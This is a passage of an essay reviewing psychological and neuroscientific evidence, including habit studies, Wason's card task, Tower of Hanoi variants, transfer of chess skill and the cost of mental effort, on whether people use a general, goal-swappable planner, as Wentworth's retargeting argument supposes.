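If people act from stored values, they should sometimes keep working for things they no longer want. The standard test is outcome devaluation, in which an experimenter trains an animal or a person to do something for a reward, makes the reward worthless, and watches whether the behaviour continues. The experimenter gives no rewards during the final test, because receiving an unwanted one would teach the subject that the action is no longer worthwhile. The test is meant to show what the subject does with what it already knows.

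In 1982, Christopher Adams reported that rats trained briefly to press a lever for sugar pressed less after he made sugar unpleasant to them by pairing it with illness. Rats with much more training kept pressing. Long practice seemed to have turned a choice into a habit, meaning an action that a situation triggers regardless of what its outcome is now worth. Elizabeth Tricomi, Bernard Balleine and John O'Doherty reported a similar effect in people in 2009. Participants trained for one day to press buttons for snacks responded less for a snack after eating their fill of it, while participants trained for three days kept responding.

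The effect of overtraining has proved hard to reproduce in people. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments that tried to create habits by overtraining, and all five failed. People with more training were about as ready to stop working for a devalued outcome as people with less.

This suggests that even a well-practised action stays under the control of its current goal, which seems to favour retargeting, but the participants had only a few days of practice, whereas someone may drive the same way home for years. They also knew they were in an experiment, where an outcome that had just become worthless was the most conspicuous thing. Robert Hardwick and colleagues found in 2019 that a habit can be present without affecting what people do. Participants practised which key to press for each of several symbols over a number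 of days, and then some of the pairings changed. With enough time, participants pressed the new key, but when they had to answer very quickly, they often pressed the old one. The old response was apparently ready first, and people could override it if they had a moment.

Passing a devaluation test doesn't show that someone simulates outcomes. Musial and colleagues note that in such tests the outcome whose value changes comes immediately after the action, and the successor representation handles such changes easily. So a person may stop pressing a button for a snack she no longer wants and still have a deeper habit, a fixed expectation about where a familiar course of action leads. Momennejad and colleagues call this a subtler and more cognitive notion of habit, and devaluation tests weren't designed to detect it.

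In the study by Musial and colleagues, half the participants played in a virtual bar, where the rewards were glasses of a drink they liked. These participants, light and heavy drinkers alike, seemed to rely more on stored values than those who looked for cash in the apartment, though the underlying task was the same. The room and the reward changed together, so the study can't separate their effects. If the reward caused the difference, changing the goal also changed how people chose, which wouldn't happen with a search component whose goal could be swapped without affecting how it searches.

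### Whether heuristics depend on the goal

Wentworth's case for a general planner rests partly on the claim that heuristics "tend to depend on the environment, but not on the exact objective". One reason he gives is that an environment puts the same constraints on everything a person does there. Money, hours in the day, the law and the speed of a car limit nearly every plan, and usually the same few are the tightest, so a heuristic based on the tightest constraint will serve many goals. His other reason, which he calls natural abstraction, is that distant parts of the world affect each other only through a few summary quantities, because noise wipes out the rest. Someone across the bay, for example, is affected by when the ferry leaves and how full it is, but not by which crew member untied the rope. Anyone whose plans involve the ferry should therefore attend to the same few quantities.

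He makes a similar claim about cached solutions. Getting money or finding a free hour is a step in many plans, so a stored solution to either helps people reach many goals faster.

The claim holds better for some heuristics than for others. Straight-line distance is easy to recompute for a new destination, but no simple substitution turns a chess program's estimate of its chances of winning into a guide to some other aim. Wentworth's examples adjust as easily as distance does. In a comment summarising the post, Leon Lang added the restriction that heuristics seem not to depend on the goal "at least for similar types of goals", such as reaching one city or another. With that restriction the claim is plausible, and the reward experiments modestly support it, since people reuse what they know of an environment when the rewards change.

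*The Impact of Goal Specificity on Strategy Use and the Acquisition of Problem Structure* (Vollmeyer, Burns and Holyoak, 1996) complicates the idea that people can easily redirect their search to a new goal. Participants adjusted inputs such as salt and temperature in a simulated water tank and saw how the numbers of several sea creatures changed. Some had a specific target for the creatures from the beginning, while others were free to explore how the tank worked. The explorers learned more about which input affected which creature. The two groups did about equally well on the original target, but the explorers did better on a new one.

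People with a target tended to adjust the inputs to get closer to it, which is reasonable for reaching the target but a poor way to discover the underlying rule. The tank was the same for everyone, so the difference in what they learned came from the goal. Even heuristics that depend only on the environment require knowledge of it, and people pursuing a goal gather the knowledge they need for that goal. The gaps in their knowledge appear only when the goal changes, so they are easy to miss in people who are doing well at their usual work.

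In *People Construct Simplified Mental Representations to Plan* (2022), Mark Ho and colleagues found that the current goal also shapes how people picture an environment that is fully in view. Participants moved a marker across a grid to a destination, going around several blocks, and then reported how aware they had been of each block. Ho and colleagues had built a model of a planner that leaves out a block when the effort of including it outweighs the benefit of a better route. Participants were more aware of the blocks that this model would keep. A small block beside the best path mattered much more than a large block far from any sensible route to the destination.

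A simplified map is a heuristic, and making one is very close to what Wentworth calls relaxation. Ho's experiments add the finding that people choose which constraints to ignore based on the destination. If the destination moves to the far corner, the map has to include the large block again. Lang partly anticipated this in the same comment, where he doubted that "relax the problem" is a clear instruction, because one already needs some idea of which parts of the problem can safely be dropped.

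So the evidence goes against the claim that people's heuristics hardly depend on the objective, except among closely related goals. It fits better with Wentworth's other answer, that people have a general way of producing heuristics. Participants in Ho's mazes seem to have made a new simplification for each new layout and destination within moments, as such a method would. If that is how people cope with a new goal, then the shortcuts are temporary and specific, but the ability to make them carries over. Retargeting such a mind would require some rebuilding of shortcuts each time, and more where earlier goals had left gaps in what the person knew.

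Every goal in these mazes was a place to reach, so the experiments can't show whether the same ability would help someone who had to switch from finding the shortest path to a different kind of task, such as designing a maze in which other people get lost.

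## How reasoning depends on what a problem is about

When Benito turned from housing to web forums and then to book parcels, both his goal and the subject he had to think about changed. If he used one search component throughout, he should have reasoned about equally well on each subject, apart from differences in what he knew. Psychologists test this by giving people problems that have the same logical form but different stories. Each problem includes all the information needed to solve it, so people using a general reasoning ability should do about equally well with any of the stories.

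### Four cards and a rule

The psychologist Peter Wason devised the best-known of these problems in 1966. In the usual version, which *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* reproduces, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Someone claims that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The task is to name the cards one must turn over to check the claim.

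Only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule, so the only cards worth turning are those that could have that pair. The A might have an odd number on its back, and the 7 might have a vowel. The K can't break the rule. The 4 can't either, because the rule allows both vowels and consonants to have even numbers.

Only five of the first 128 students Wason tested chose A and 7, while 46% chose A and 4, and 33% chose A alone. *The Brain Structure and Intrinsic Characters of Falsification Thinking in Conditional Proposition Testing* puts the usual success rate at 10% or less and notes that researchers have found low rates in many times and places. Even after Wason explained to people, with examples, that they should not read the rule backwards, very few got the whole answer right.

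In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox asked students in Florida to imagine that they were police officers enforcing the rule "If a person is drinking beer, then the person must be over 19." Each card stood for one drinker, with the drink on one side and the age on the other.

| Role in the rule | Letters and numbers | Drinkers | Could the hidden side break the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The "if" part is true | A | Beer | Yes |
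| The "if" part is false | K | Cola | No |
| The "then" part is true | 4 | 22 years old | No |
| The "then" part is false | 7 | 16 years old | Yes |

Nearly three-quarters of the 40 students picked the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, but none solved the version with letters. Marco Ragni, Ilir Kola and Philip Johnson-Laird pooled 228 experiments of this kind in 2018. About a fifth of answers were correct when the rule was abstract, about a third when it was an everyday generalisation, and about three-fifths when it was about what people may or must do.

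The two versions differ in their goals as well as their stories. In the card problem, people check whether a rule is true, while in the police officer problem they take the rule for granted and look for people who break it. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether the two rules even have the same logical form, since "must be over 19" is still the law when someone breaks it. So part of the gap may come from the change of goal, and a planner with a replaceable goal shouldn't show that kind of effect.

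### Why the drinkers are easier

Students in Florida knew the drinking law, and Griggs and Cox thought they might have remembered cases of people breaking it. Leda Cosmides tested this in 1989 with unfamiliar rules. In one story about an imaginary tribe, a man may eat cassava root, a prized food, only if he has a tattoo on his face. About three-quarters of people chose the right cards, compared with about a fifth when the same unfamiliar words described only a regularity. Cosmides argued that evolution had given people a specialised ability to reason about social exchange, in which someone who takes a benefit must meet a requirement, and to look for cheats.

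Her most revealing test reversed the rule to "If a man has a tattoo on his face, then he eats cassava root." Logically, one should check the men with tattoos and the men eating something else. Most people instead checked the men without tattoos and the men eating cassava. Those choices catch cheats but are logically wrong, so skill at applying logical form can't explain people's success on the original rule.

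However, people also do well with rules that don't involve exchange. In 1990, Ken Manktelow and David Over reported good performance on the rule that anyone who clears up spilt blood must wear rubber gloves. Cosmides and her colleagues replied that a separate ability deals with hazards. Valerie Stone and colleagues provided some evidence for this in 2002, when they described a man with brain damage who solved 70% of problems about precautions but only 39% of those about social exchange, while healthy people did about equally well on both. But this evidence comes from a single patient, and a theory that adds a new ability whenever people succeed with a new kind of rule becomes hard to refute.

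Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed in 1985 that people learn general schemas from everyday life, including one for permission. It holds that a person who wants to take an action must first satisfy a precondition, and that a person who hasn't satisfied it must not take the action. This schema covers the cassava, beer and blood problems. When Cheng and Holyoak gave people only the abstract rule "If one is to take action A, then one must first satisfy precondition P," 61% solved the problem, compared with 19% for a rule about cards. But in 1990, Sherri Jackson and Richard Griggs found that this success depended on the wording. The card for the unmet precondition stated explicitly that the person had not satisfied it, and when the card only implied this, the advantage largely disappeared.

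Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto argued in 1995 that most people choose cards without reasoning about them, turning those that seem likely to tell them something worth knowing for little mental effort. An underage drinker is a familiar idea and matters to a police officer, while people have no word for a vowel with an odd number behind it and no reason to care about one. The researchers used this account to make other rules easy too. In one of their problems, a printing machine had been producing faulty cards with a 6 on the front and the wrong letter on the back, and its repairer claimed to have fixed it. More than half the participants chose the right cards, although the problem involved no permission or cheating. Cosmides, Laurence Fiddick and John Tooby replied that a person has to recognise a situation as an exchange or a hazard before anything in it can seem relevant,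 and that specialised knowledge lets them do this.

These theories disagree about whether the knowledge is innate, learned or a by-product of how people interpret what they hear. In all of them, people usually reach the right answer without applying a rule of logic that works for any content. But within a subject they understand, people can change goals easily. In 1992, Gerd Gigerenzer and Klaus Hug gave people the rule that an employee who works at the weekend gets a day off during the week. Participants who read the story as employees mostly checked those who had worked at the weekend and those who had got no day off. Those who read it as the employer mostly checked those who had not worked and those who had taken a day off. Both groups saw the same rule and cards, but each chose the cards that could reveal a breach that harmed its own side.

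The four-card task is therefore poor evidence that people lack a planner whose goal can change. It is better evidence that such a planner, if people have one, works only on subjects they already know how to think about.

### One puzzle, several stories

The Tower of Hanoi avoids the dispute about logical form, because its variants differ only in their stories. In the three-disc puzzle, the player must move a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, moving one disc at a time, taking only the top disc from a peg, and never putting a disc on a smaller one. In 1985, Kenneth Kotovsky, John Hayes and Herbert Simon compared the puzzle with stories about three monsters who each start with a crystal globe. In one story, the monsters pass the globes around. A monster with two globes may pass on only the larger, and nobody may pass a globe to a monster who holds a larger one. In another story,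 the monsters keep their own globes but make them shrink or swell. If two globes are the same size, only the one held by the larger monster may change, and it may not take on the size of a globe held by an even larger monster.

| Tower of Hanoi | Globes change hands | Globes change size |
|---|---|---|
| Disc | Globe | Monster |
| Peg | Monster | Size of globe |
| Smaller disc | Larger globe | Larger monster |
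| Move a disc to another peg | Pass a globe to another monster | Change a globe to another size |

Each version has 27 possible positions (3 × 3 × 3), and the same moves connect them. A program that searched through the positions would do the same work on all three versions. People took about two minutes on the discs, about 14 minutes when the globes changed hands, and about 29 minutes when the globes changed size.

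Kotovsky and colleagues recorded what people said as they worked and the timing of their moves. People spent most of their time exploring, then solved the puzzle quickly once they could plan two moves ahead. Planning two moves ahead requires imagining one move and remembering the result while checking the rules for the next. With discs, the rules take little effort because people can see that a large disc doesn't belong on a small one. With globes that change size, people have to compare the monsters' sizes while remembering the sizes the globes would have. People who had practised the rules until they could apply them without thinking solved the puzzle faster.

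This fits the structural claim fairly well. People seem to plan the same way in every version of the problem, using a limited working memory that some stories fill before planning can start. The story still affects how well a person reasons at a given level of effort, so a measure of performance has to allow for it. In the earlier notation, *C* depends on how a problem is presented as well as on the goal *g* and the effort *e*.

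Intuitive physics has a similar case. People make striking errors when they draw the path of a weight cut loose from a swinging pendulum. *Tangled Physics*, a paper on how people reason about knots, describes later work in which the pendulum moved on a screen and people positioned a cup to catch the weight. They did much better, though the weight falls the same way in both tasks.

People can also fail to use an answer they already have. In 1935, the psychologist Karl Duncker posed a problem about a patient with an inoperable stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim weak rays from many directions so that they meet at the tumour. Only about one student in ten finds it.

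Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak gave students a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on every road will explode under a large force, so he splits his army into small groups that converge on the fortress by different roads. The students then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without damaging the healthy tissue around it. About three in ten solved this problem unaided, and about three-quarters did when the experimenter added that the story might help. The hint contained no information about rays or tumours. Nearly half the students therefore had a usable solution in memory and the ability to adapt it, but didn't connect the story to the problem because one was about war and the other about medicine. In later experiments, students who compared two such stories and described what they had in common were more likely to make the connection unprompted.

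The results fit poorly with general search. Wentworth's account allows for cached solutions and predicts that people will search when they have none. But nine in ten students searched without finding a solution that they understood as soon as they saw it. The students with the hint did well because someone else had done the hard part, noticing that one problem resembled another.

### Chess masters and the failure of distant transfer

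In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about four. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master did no better than the beginner. Later studies found that masters keep a small advantage even with random positions, probably because a few familiar patterns turn up by chance. Most of the master's advantage comes from knowing tens of thousands of patterns that occur in real games, not from a better memory for any arrangement of pieces.

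The patterns help with choosing moves too. In the 1940s, Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist and chess player, asked players of different strengths to think aloud. The best ones didn't look much further ahead than good amateurs, but they considered better moves from the start. Later studies found that stronger players do search somewhat deeper, but a good part of their skill lies in which moves come to mind. Shah made the same point about AI systems, arguing that a search that can examine only a few plans depends on whatever proposes them.

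If chess players exercised a general planner for years, one might expect them to plan better elsewhere. In 2016, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet pooled many experiments and found that chess lessons improved children's schoolwork and reasoning by about a third of a standard deviation. But few of the experiments compared chess with another new and interesting activity, so excitement and extra attention might have produced the gain. In 2019, they and their colleagues combined meta-analyses of several kinds of training, including working-memory exercises, music, chess and video games. People improved at tasks similar to those they had practised, but their average gain on dissimilar tasks was zero after correcting for placebo effects and journals' preference for positive results.

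These findings are strong evidence against the idea that practice in one field strengthens a general faculty. They are weaker evidence against the structural claim, because people might use one planner for everything without practice improving it. A planner with a fixed capacity and a mind with only separate skills would both produce the pattern Sala and Gobet found, so their data can't distinguish between the two. But much of what looks like general ability in an expert must be specific to the field, since it doesn't transfer to others.

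### Separate networks for physical problems

If specialised reasoning relies on its own brain systems, scans might reveal them. Researchers have looked hardest for a system that deals with objects and tools. Mitko, Navarro-Cebrián and colleagues (2024), in *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics*, found that people who did well on one kind of physical prediction also did well on different kinds, and that differences in spatial ability and working memory didn't explain this.

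*Shaping the physical world to our ends through the left PF technical-cognition area* (Osiurak, Federico and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a small region in the left parietal lobe, called PF, is central to what the paper calls technical reasoning. In one experiment, 34 people worked out how to move a red cube trapped in a glass box and chose a tool for the job. In another, 35 people solved physical problems without tools, picked endings for cartoons and did puzzles like Raven's matrices. PF was more active during the physical problems and the cartoons than during easier control tasks. It showed no such difference for the matrices, which were also harder than their control task, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the activity. Osiurak and colleagues acknowledge that other studies have found activity in PF during tasks that need no physical reasoning, such as language tasks, and that their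 own pictures may have led people to imagine hand movements.

Pramod, Hutchinson and Kanwisher (2025), in *Intuitive physical and domain-general reasoning are dissociable in the human brain*, scanned 20 people to compare a wider physical-reasoning network with the multiple-demand network. In their usual task, people watch a video of an unstable tower of blocks and judge whether more blocks would land on the red or the green half of the floor. In the control task, they judge whether the same tower has more blue or more yellow blocks. The two networks overlapped by only 0.08, on a scale where 0 means no shared points and 1 means identical maps. At rest, activity was also more closely correlated between parts of the same network (about 0.5) than between parts of different networks (0.29).

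The separation between the multiple-demand network and the physical-reasoning areas is clearer in one direction than the other. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physical reasoning is not mediated by linguistic nor exclusively domain-general abstract representations*, found that the multiple-demand network responded only weakly to the tower judgements. But most of the physical-reasoning areas responded strongly when people had to remember eight locations on a grid instead of four, a task with no physics in it. Maione and Liu (2026), in the preprint *Distinct and shared neural resources between processing of dynamic physical objects and spatial working memory*, report the same asymmetry in 28 people who tracked dots that either bounced like billiard balls or chased each other like animals. The areas that preferred billiard balls responded just as strongly to a harder memory task.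 People whose responses there were stronger also remembered the locations more accurately (a correlation of 0.52).

Maione and Liu also show that noisy measurements can make overlap misleadingly low. Even two scans of the same person doing the same task overlapped by only 0.43 on average. After they corrected for this noise, the physics and memory maps overlapped about half as much as they could have. Still, fewer than a third of the points that preferred physics also responded to the harder memory task, so the physics areas aren't just part of the multiple-demand network. Maione and Liu did not find the left parietal region that Osiurak and colleagues describe.

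Evidence from brain damage further complicates the idea of a single technical system. In *Dissociation Between Physical Reasoning and Tool Use in Individuals With Left Hemisphere Brain Damage*, Liu, Karakose-Akbiyik and colleagues (2026) tested 11 people who had had strokes. One could no longer mime the use of familiar tools but often judged mass, speed and timing better than healthy people did. Another mimed well but struggled with some of the physical judgements. Miming the use of a hammer may depend more on remembered movements than on reasoning, but *Novel tool use does not depend on mechanical reasoning*, a preprint on people with similar disorders, argues that using unfamiliar tools doesn't depend on mechanical reasoning either. It also points out that earlier work was circular, because it took failure with new tools as proof of the faulty reasoning that was supposed to cause that failure.

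Different kinds of logical reasoning may rely on different brain areas. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language*. When people had to discover a rule from examples, such as the one that turns the list 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7, their multiple-demand network responded strongly. The second kind involved arguments such as "If the block is large, then it is not yellow. The block is yellow. So, the block is not large." These were harder than arguments that run forwards from "the block is large", but they drew no extra response from the multiple-demand network. Other frontal and parietal areas responded instead. People miss this same backward step when they leave the 7 unturned in Wason's problem.

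Mole and colleagues found evidence for the opposite in patients, since damage to one right frontal network impaired both analogies and deductions. The studies may not conflict, because Kean and colleagues measured the difference between hard and easy deductions. They would have missed a region that both kinds needed equally, though damage to it would impair both.

The brain is partly specialised for reasoning about different kinds of problems. The evidence for some specialisation is good, especially for physical prediction, but the specialised areas also do other work. Nobody has yet used magnetic stimulation to disrupt the areas involved in physical prediction and check whether this impairs only physical reasoning, which would be a stronger test than any of these comparisons.

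### Methods learned from other people

A defender of general-purpose search can reply that people can overcome the influence of a problem's subject matter. Someone who has learned a little logic can write Wason's rule as "if P, then Q", note that only P together with not-Q breaks it, and check whether each card could have that pair. This method works whether the rule is about vowels, drinkers or tattoos. Algebra likewise lets a person use the same steps to solve a problem about trains and one about wages. In the problem about monsters and globes, writing down the positions helps because people would otherwise lose track of them in working memory.

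People learn these methods from others. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) that many distinctively human ways of thinking are learned this way. Reading is her clearest example. Writing is only a few thousand years old, too recent for people to have evolved a faculty for reading, yet practised readers read quickly and without effort. Heyes thinks that genes provide powerful general abilities to learn and remember and a tendency to attend to other people, and that social life builds the rest, including imitation and the understanding of other minds. Her most disputed claim is that this account also applies to language. Formal logic is more easily shown to be learned from others than any of these, because it has a recorded history and people learn it in classrooms.

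Alexander Luria, a Soviet psychologist, found evidence of such learning in Central Asia in the early 1930s. He told villagers that all bears are white in the Far North, where there is snow, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the Far North. He then asked what colour the bears there are. Many who had never been to school declined to answer, saying they had not been there and spoke only of what they had seen. Those with even a little schooling usually answered that the bears were white. Those who declined may have thought it foolish to vouch for a stranger's claims, which is a sensible attitude and not a lack of reasoning. But Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole later separated the effects of schooling and literacy by studying the Vai people of Liberia, many of whom learn their own script outside school. Schooling made people more likely to justify an answer from the premises, while knowing the script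 alone made little difference.

Formal training also has limits. In 1986, Cheng, Holyoak and two colleagues tested students before and after a university course in logic and found that it hardly improved their choices in Wason's task. Lessons about permission and obligation helped more. The same year, Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Richard Nisbett taught people the law of large numbers, the principle that bigger samples are more reliable. After a brief lesson, people applied it to problems about many subjects, including ones their examples had not covered. So an abstract method can transfer widely, but this seems easiest when people already have a rough version of the idea.

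This suggests a shared system that does less than the structural claim assumes. The system seems able to plan in any subject once a problem is in a form it can handle, as people finally did with the globes. Specialised knowledge puts some problems in that form, and teaching does it for others. Without either, people often fail at problems with short solutions, however hard they try. So even a planner that accepts any goal would need a suitable description of the problem, which changing the goal doesn't provide.

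Wentworth could answer that learning a method that works for any content is a sign of general ability, and that no set of fixed specialists could do it. That seems right, and it is the best argument for a general component in this part of the evidence. But learning a method is different from inventing one. Algebra took many people many centuries to develop, and hardly any student would invent it alone in response to a new goal. Educated adults can handle odd requests partly because the methods they learned from others are general. Unlike a mother's knowledge of her child or a master's knowledge of chess positions, these methods don't depend on what the person wants to use them for.

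## The cost of mental effort and the pull of reward on attention

Someone who learned at school to rewrite the rule in Wason's selection task as "if P, then Q" may still turn over the wrong cards, because using the method takes effort and little depends on the answer. When people do badly at a goal they have adopted, they may lack the ability, or they may have decided that it isn't worth the effort. A single planner that accepted any goal but took a lot of effort to run would work harder on some goals than on others. This would produce allocation entanglement but not competence entanglement.

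### The expected value of control

*The expected value of control* (Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen, 2013) presents a theory of how people decide how hard to think. In this theory, control is whatever lets a person pursue a goal despite distractions or strong habits. The usual example is the Stroop task, in which people see a word such as GREEN printed in red and have to name the colour of the print. Adults read so automatically that the word interferes, so naming the colour takes control, while reading the word takes hardly any.

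Shenhav and colleagues treat control as a signal with an identity, such as "name the colour", and an intensity. The expected value of a signal in a given state is

EVC(signal, state) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Pr(outcome<sub>*i*</sub> | signal, state) × Value(outcome<sub>*i*</sub>) − Cost(signal).

The expected value of a signal is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability under that signal, minus the signal's cost, which rises with its intensity. The theory is that people choose the signal with the highest expected value.

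Suppose a hotel's night clerk has to check the day's receipts and gets a bonus if her total is correct. She can copy the figures without thinking, make a moderate effort, or concentrate fully. The cost of the effort is what she would pay to avoid it.

| Effort | Chance of a correct total | Cost | Expected value with a $10 bonus | With a $20 bonus | With a $30 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | $0 | $5.00 | $10.00 | $15.00 |
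| Moderate | 75% | $3 | $4.50 | $12.00 | $19.50 |
| Full | 95% | $8 | $1.50 | $11.00 | $20.50 |

With a $10 bonus, her best choice is to make no effort, so she gets the total wrong half the time even though she could get it right 95% of the time. Her skills and instructions are the same in all three cases, and only the size of the bonus changes how well she does. An employer who offered $10 and looked only at her results would underestimate her ability.

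Task difficulty also matters. If smudged receipts cut her chances to 10%, 50% and 90%, the $20 bonus makes full effort worthwhile, because the three values become $2, $7 and $10. If half the receipts are missing and she has a 5% chance whatever she does, she should not try. In 2008, Michael Richter and colleagues measured effort by the response of people's hearts and blood vessels, and also found that it rose as a task became harder but not when the task was impossible.

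The value of an outcome includes what it leads to:

Value(outcome) = immediate reward + γ max<sub>*i*</sub> EVC(signal<sub>*i*</sub>, outcome),

where γ, between 0 and 1, discounts the future. A correct total might also spare the clerk an hour of looking for the mistake tomorrow. If that is worth $10 to her now, the $10 bonus has the same effect as a $20 one, and she makes a moderate effort.

The theory separates deciding which task to pursue, and how intensely, from carrying out that decision. Shenhav and colleagues assign the decision to the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, and its execution mainly to the outer surface. But Vriens, Vassena and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning reconciles surprise, value, and control in the anterior cingulate cortex*, report that researchers still don't agree on what the region does. The equation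 could be right even if the brain computes it elsewhere. A more serious worry is that it can fit almost any behaviour if researchers choose the costs after seeing what people did, so they need to measure the costs separately.

### What people give up to avoid thinking

Wouter Kool and colleagues reported in 2010 that people tend to avoid demanding tasks even when they gain nothing by it. *Is it cognitive effort you measure?* describes their method. People repeatedly choose between two options, each of which gives them a digit to judge as odd or even or by its size. The kind of judgement changes often with one option and seldom with the other. Nobody tells them about this difference, and neither option earns them more.

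In *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, 811 people did this task and chose the option with fewer changes 65% of the time. They were able to do the harder option, getting 93% of the harder judgements right and 95% of the easier ones. People with higher IQs avoided the harder option more (a correlation of 0.21). They may have been quicker to notice which option was harder, since some evidence suggests that people who notice the difference avoid the harder option more. A larger gap in difficulty probably has a stronger effect. In *Investigating an effort avoidance account of attentional strategy choice*, which used a different pair of tasks, 92% of participants chose the easier one more often.

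Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013), in *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, measured the cost in money. They gave 25 young and 25 older adults the N-back, a memory task in which people see letters one at a time and judge whether each matches the one N places earlier. After practising, participants chose between repeating the 1-back for $1 and a harder level for $2. The offer for the 1-back then rose if they had chosen the harder level and fell if they had chosen the 1-back, with each change half the size of the last. After six choices, the offer was close to the amount at which the person had no preference between the two tasks.

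On average, young adults valued $2 for the 4-back about as much as $0.98 for the 1-back, so they would give up $1.02 to avoid the harder task. Older adults would give up $1.60. People also make more mistakes at harder levels, which might have put them off. But the experimenters paid for sustained effort, not accuracy, and people still valued the harder levels less after Westbrook and colleagues controlled for accuracy and speed.

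*Domain-general cognitive motivation* reports a similar experiment with two tasks, the N-back memory task and understanding speech through noise. People wanted more money for the harder levels of both, as we would expect if both tasks relied on one system that takes effort to use. At the hardest level, though, people discounted rewards for the speech task more than for the memory task.

*The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) examined how mental effort feels, which people's choices don't show. It pooled 170 studies with 358 tasks and 4,670 people, all of which used the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about how demanding a task was. For each additional point of effort people reported, their unpleasant feelings were 0.85 points higher on average. The relationship was somewhat weaker in Asia than in Europe and North America, but it held for people with and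 without a university education, and for varied and repetitive tasks. David and colleagues suggest that mental effort is inherently unpleasant.

Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026), in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, call this premature. They argue that the effort question measures how difficult a task is, not how intensely people think. The question about unpleasant feelings is about frustration, which may come from failing. They also say it is unclear whether any of the studies included thinking that people began for their own reasons. The pooled figure also compares tasks with one another, so it isn't direct evidence that someone who thinks harder about the same task enjoys it less.

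### People who choose the harder task

David and colleagues ask why, if effort is unpleasant, millions of people play chess. Some people say they enjoy thinking hard, and psychologists measure this with a questionnaire called the Need for Cognition scale. In the N-back experiment, some participants always chose the harder level and others always chose the easier one. These differences accounted for about 10% of the variation in scores on the scale.

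People and animals might also learn to like effort. In 1979, Robert Eisenberger and colleagues rewarded five rats for running back and forth along an alley five times, and another five for doing so once. The rats that had run more for their reward later put more effort into pressing a lever. Eisenberger proposed that effort becomes rewarding in itself if it has often led to a reward. Such experiments measure only what animals do, so the rats may have found the effort less unpleasant without enjoying it.

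David and colleagues answer that people play chess despite the effort because, for them, winning and feeling competent outweigh it. This fits the equation but is hard to test, since someone who enjoys a game can't easily say how the thinking would feel without the game. Other results suggest that the cost of effort is sometimes small. In *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice*, most people preferred the easier task, but some occasionally chose the harder one, especially when they could earn more. How much the harder task slowed a person down helped predict these choices. *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making* found that people were fairly indifferent between two similar levels of difficulty, and that some preferred the harder one.

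Whichever explanation is right, two equally able people can put very different amounts of effort into the same assigned goal. Selection for a job like Benito's presumably favours people who find it easy to make that effort.

### Why thinking has a cost

The brain uses only slightly more energy during hard thinking than at rest, so saving energy is a poor explanation for why people avoid hard thinking. In 2013, Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed that effort is the feeling of an opportunity cost. Some mental systems can serve only one task at a time, so using them for one task means giving up whatever else they could be doing. On this account, checking receipts feels harder when a friend is waiting to talk. Hillman and Bilkey (2013) objected that the model doesn't make clear how animals persist with tasks that feel effortful, particularly over a long time.

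If Kurzban is right, different tasks compete for the same machinery. That would support part of the structural claim, as task-switching costs do. But the tasks might be competing for attention or working memory, so the competition doesn't show that they share a planner.

Daniel Kahneman proposed in 1973 that effort is a limited resource that people divide among tasks. This explains why people ration it but not why a brain with tens of billions of neurons should have so little of it. In 2021, Sebastian Musslick and Jonathan Cohen traced the limit to the interference Badre described between tasks that share parts. They also argued that focusing hard on one task makes it harder to move to another, so a cost on control would keep people from concentrating too completely on one thing.

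Another possibility is that the cost comes from overriding a habit. In the model in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, a simple default policy produces habitual responses, and a control policy can depart from it. The greater the departure, the more the control costs and the longer it takes. The model measures the departure with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

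*D* = Σ<sub>*a*</sub> *π*(*a*) log<sub>2</sub>[*π*(*a*) / *π*<sub>0</sub>(*a*)],

where *π*(*a*) is the probability of response *a* under control and *π*<sub>0</sub>(*a*) is its probability by default. Suppose a person sees GREEN in red print. By default she would read the word 90% of the time and name the colour 10% of the time, while control makes her name the colour 95% of the time. Then *D* = 0.95 log<sub>2</sub>(0.95/0.10) + 0.05 log<sub>2</sub>(0.05/0.90), or about 2.9 bits. If the word were RED, both policies would favour the same answer and the cost would be close to zero. The trained model also preferred versions of the task with fewer conflicts, as people do.

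Mental effort might also have a biological cost. In 2022, Antonius Wiehler and colleagues reported that people who had done hours of demanding mental work had more glutamate in the lateral prefrontal cortex than people who had done easier work. Neurons use glutamate to signal to each other, and the researchers suggested that control becomes more costly because the brain has to keep it from building up. The finding is a correlation, and it would explain tiredness at the end of a day better than reluctance at the start of a task. *Wagers for work* notes that researchers still don't know which parts of working memory and control are most costly.

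All of these accounts are compatible with a goal-neutral engine, because each describes a reluctance to use the engine rather than a limit on what it can do. They differ on whether changing the goal would change that reluctance. On the habit account, people are reluctant to pursue a new goal partly because it departs from what they usually do, so a retargeted person might pursue it half-heartedly even with all their skills intact.

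### Colours that used to pay

People at least partly control how much effort they make, but rewards also affect their attention in ways they don't choose. *Pavlovian reward learning underlies value driven attentional capture* describes a 2011 experiment in which Brian Anderson, Patryk Laurent and Steven Yantis had people search for a red or green circle among circles of other colours and report the angle of a line inside it. One colour usually earned a larger reward and the other a smaller one. In the next phase, people looked for the odd shape in a display, such as a diamond among circles. Colour no longer mattered, and there were no more rewards. But people took longer to find the target when one of the other shapes was in a colour that had earned a reward before.

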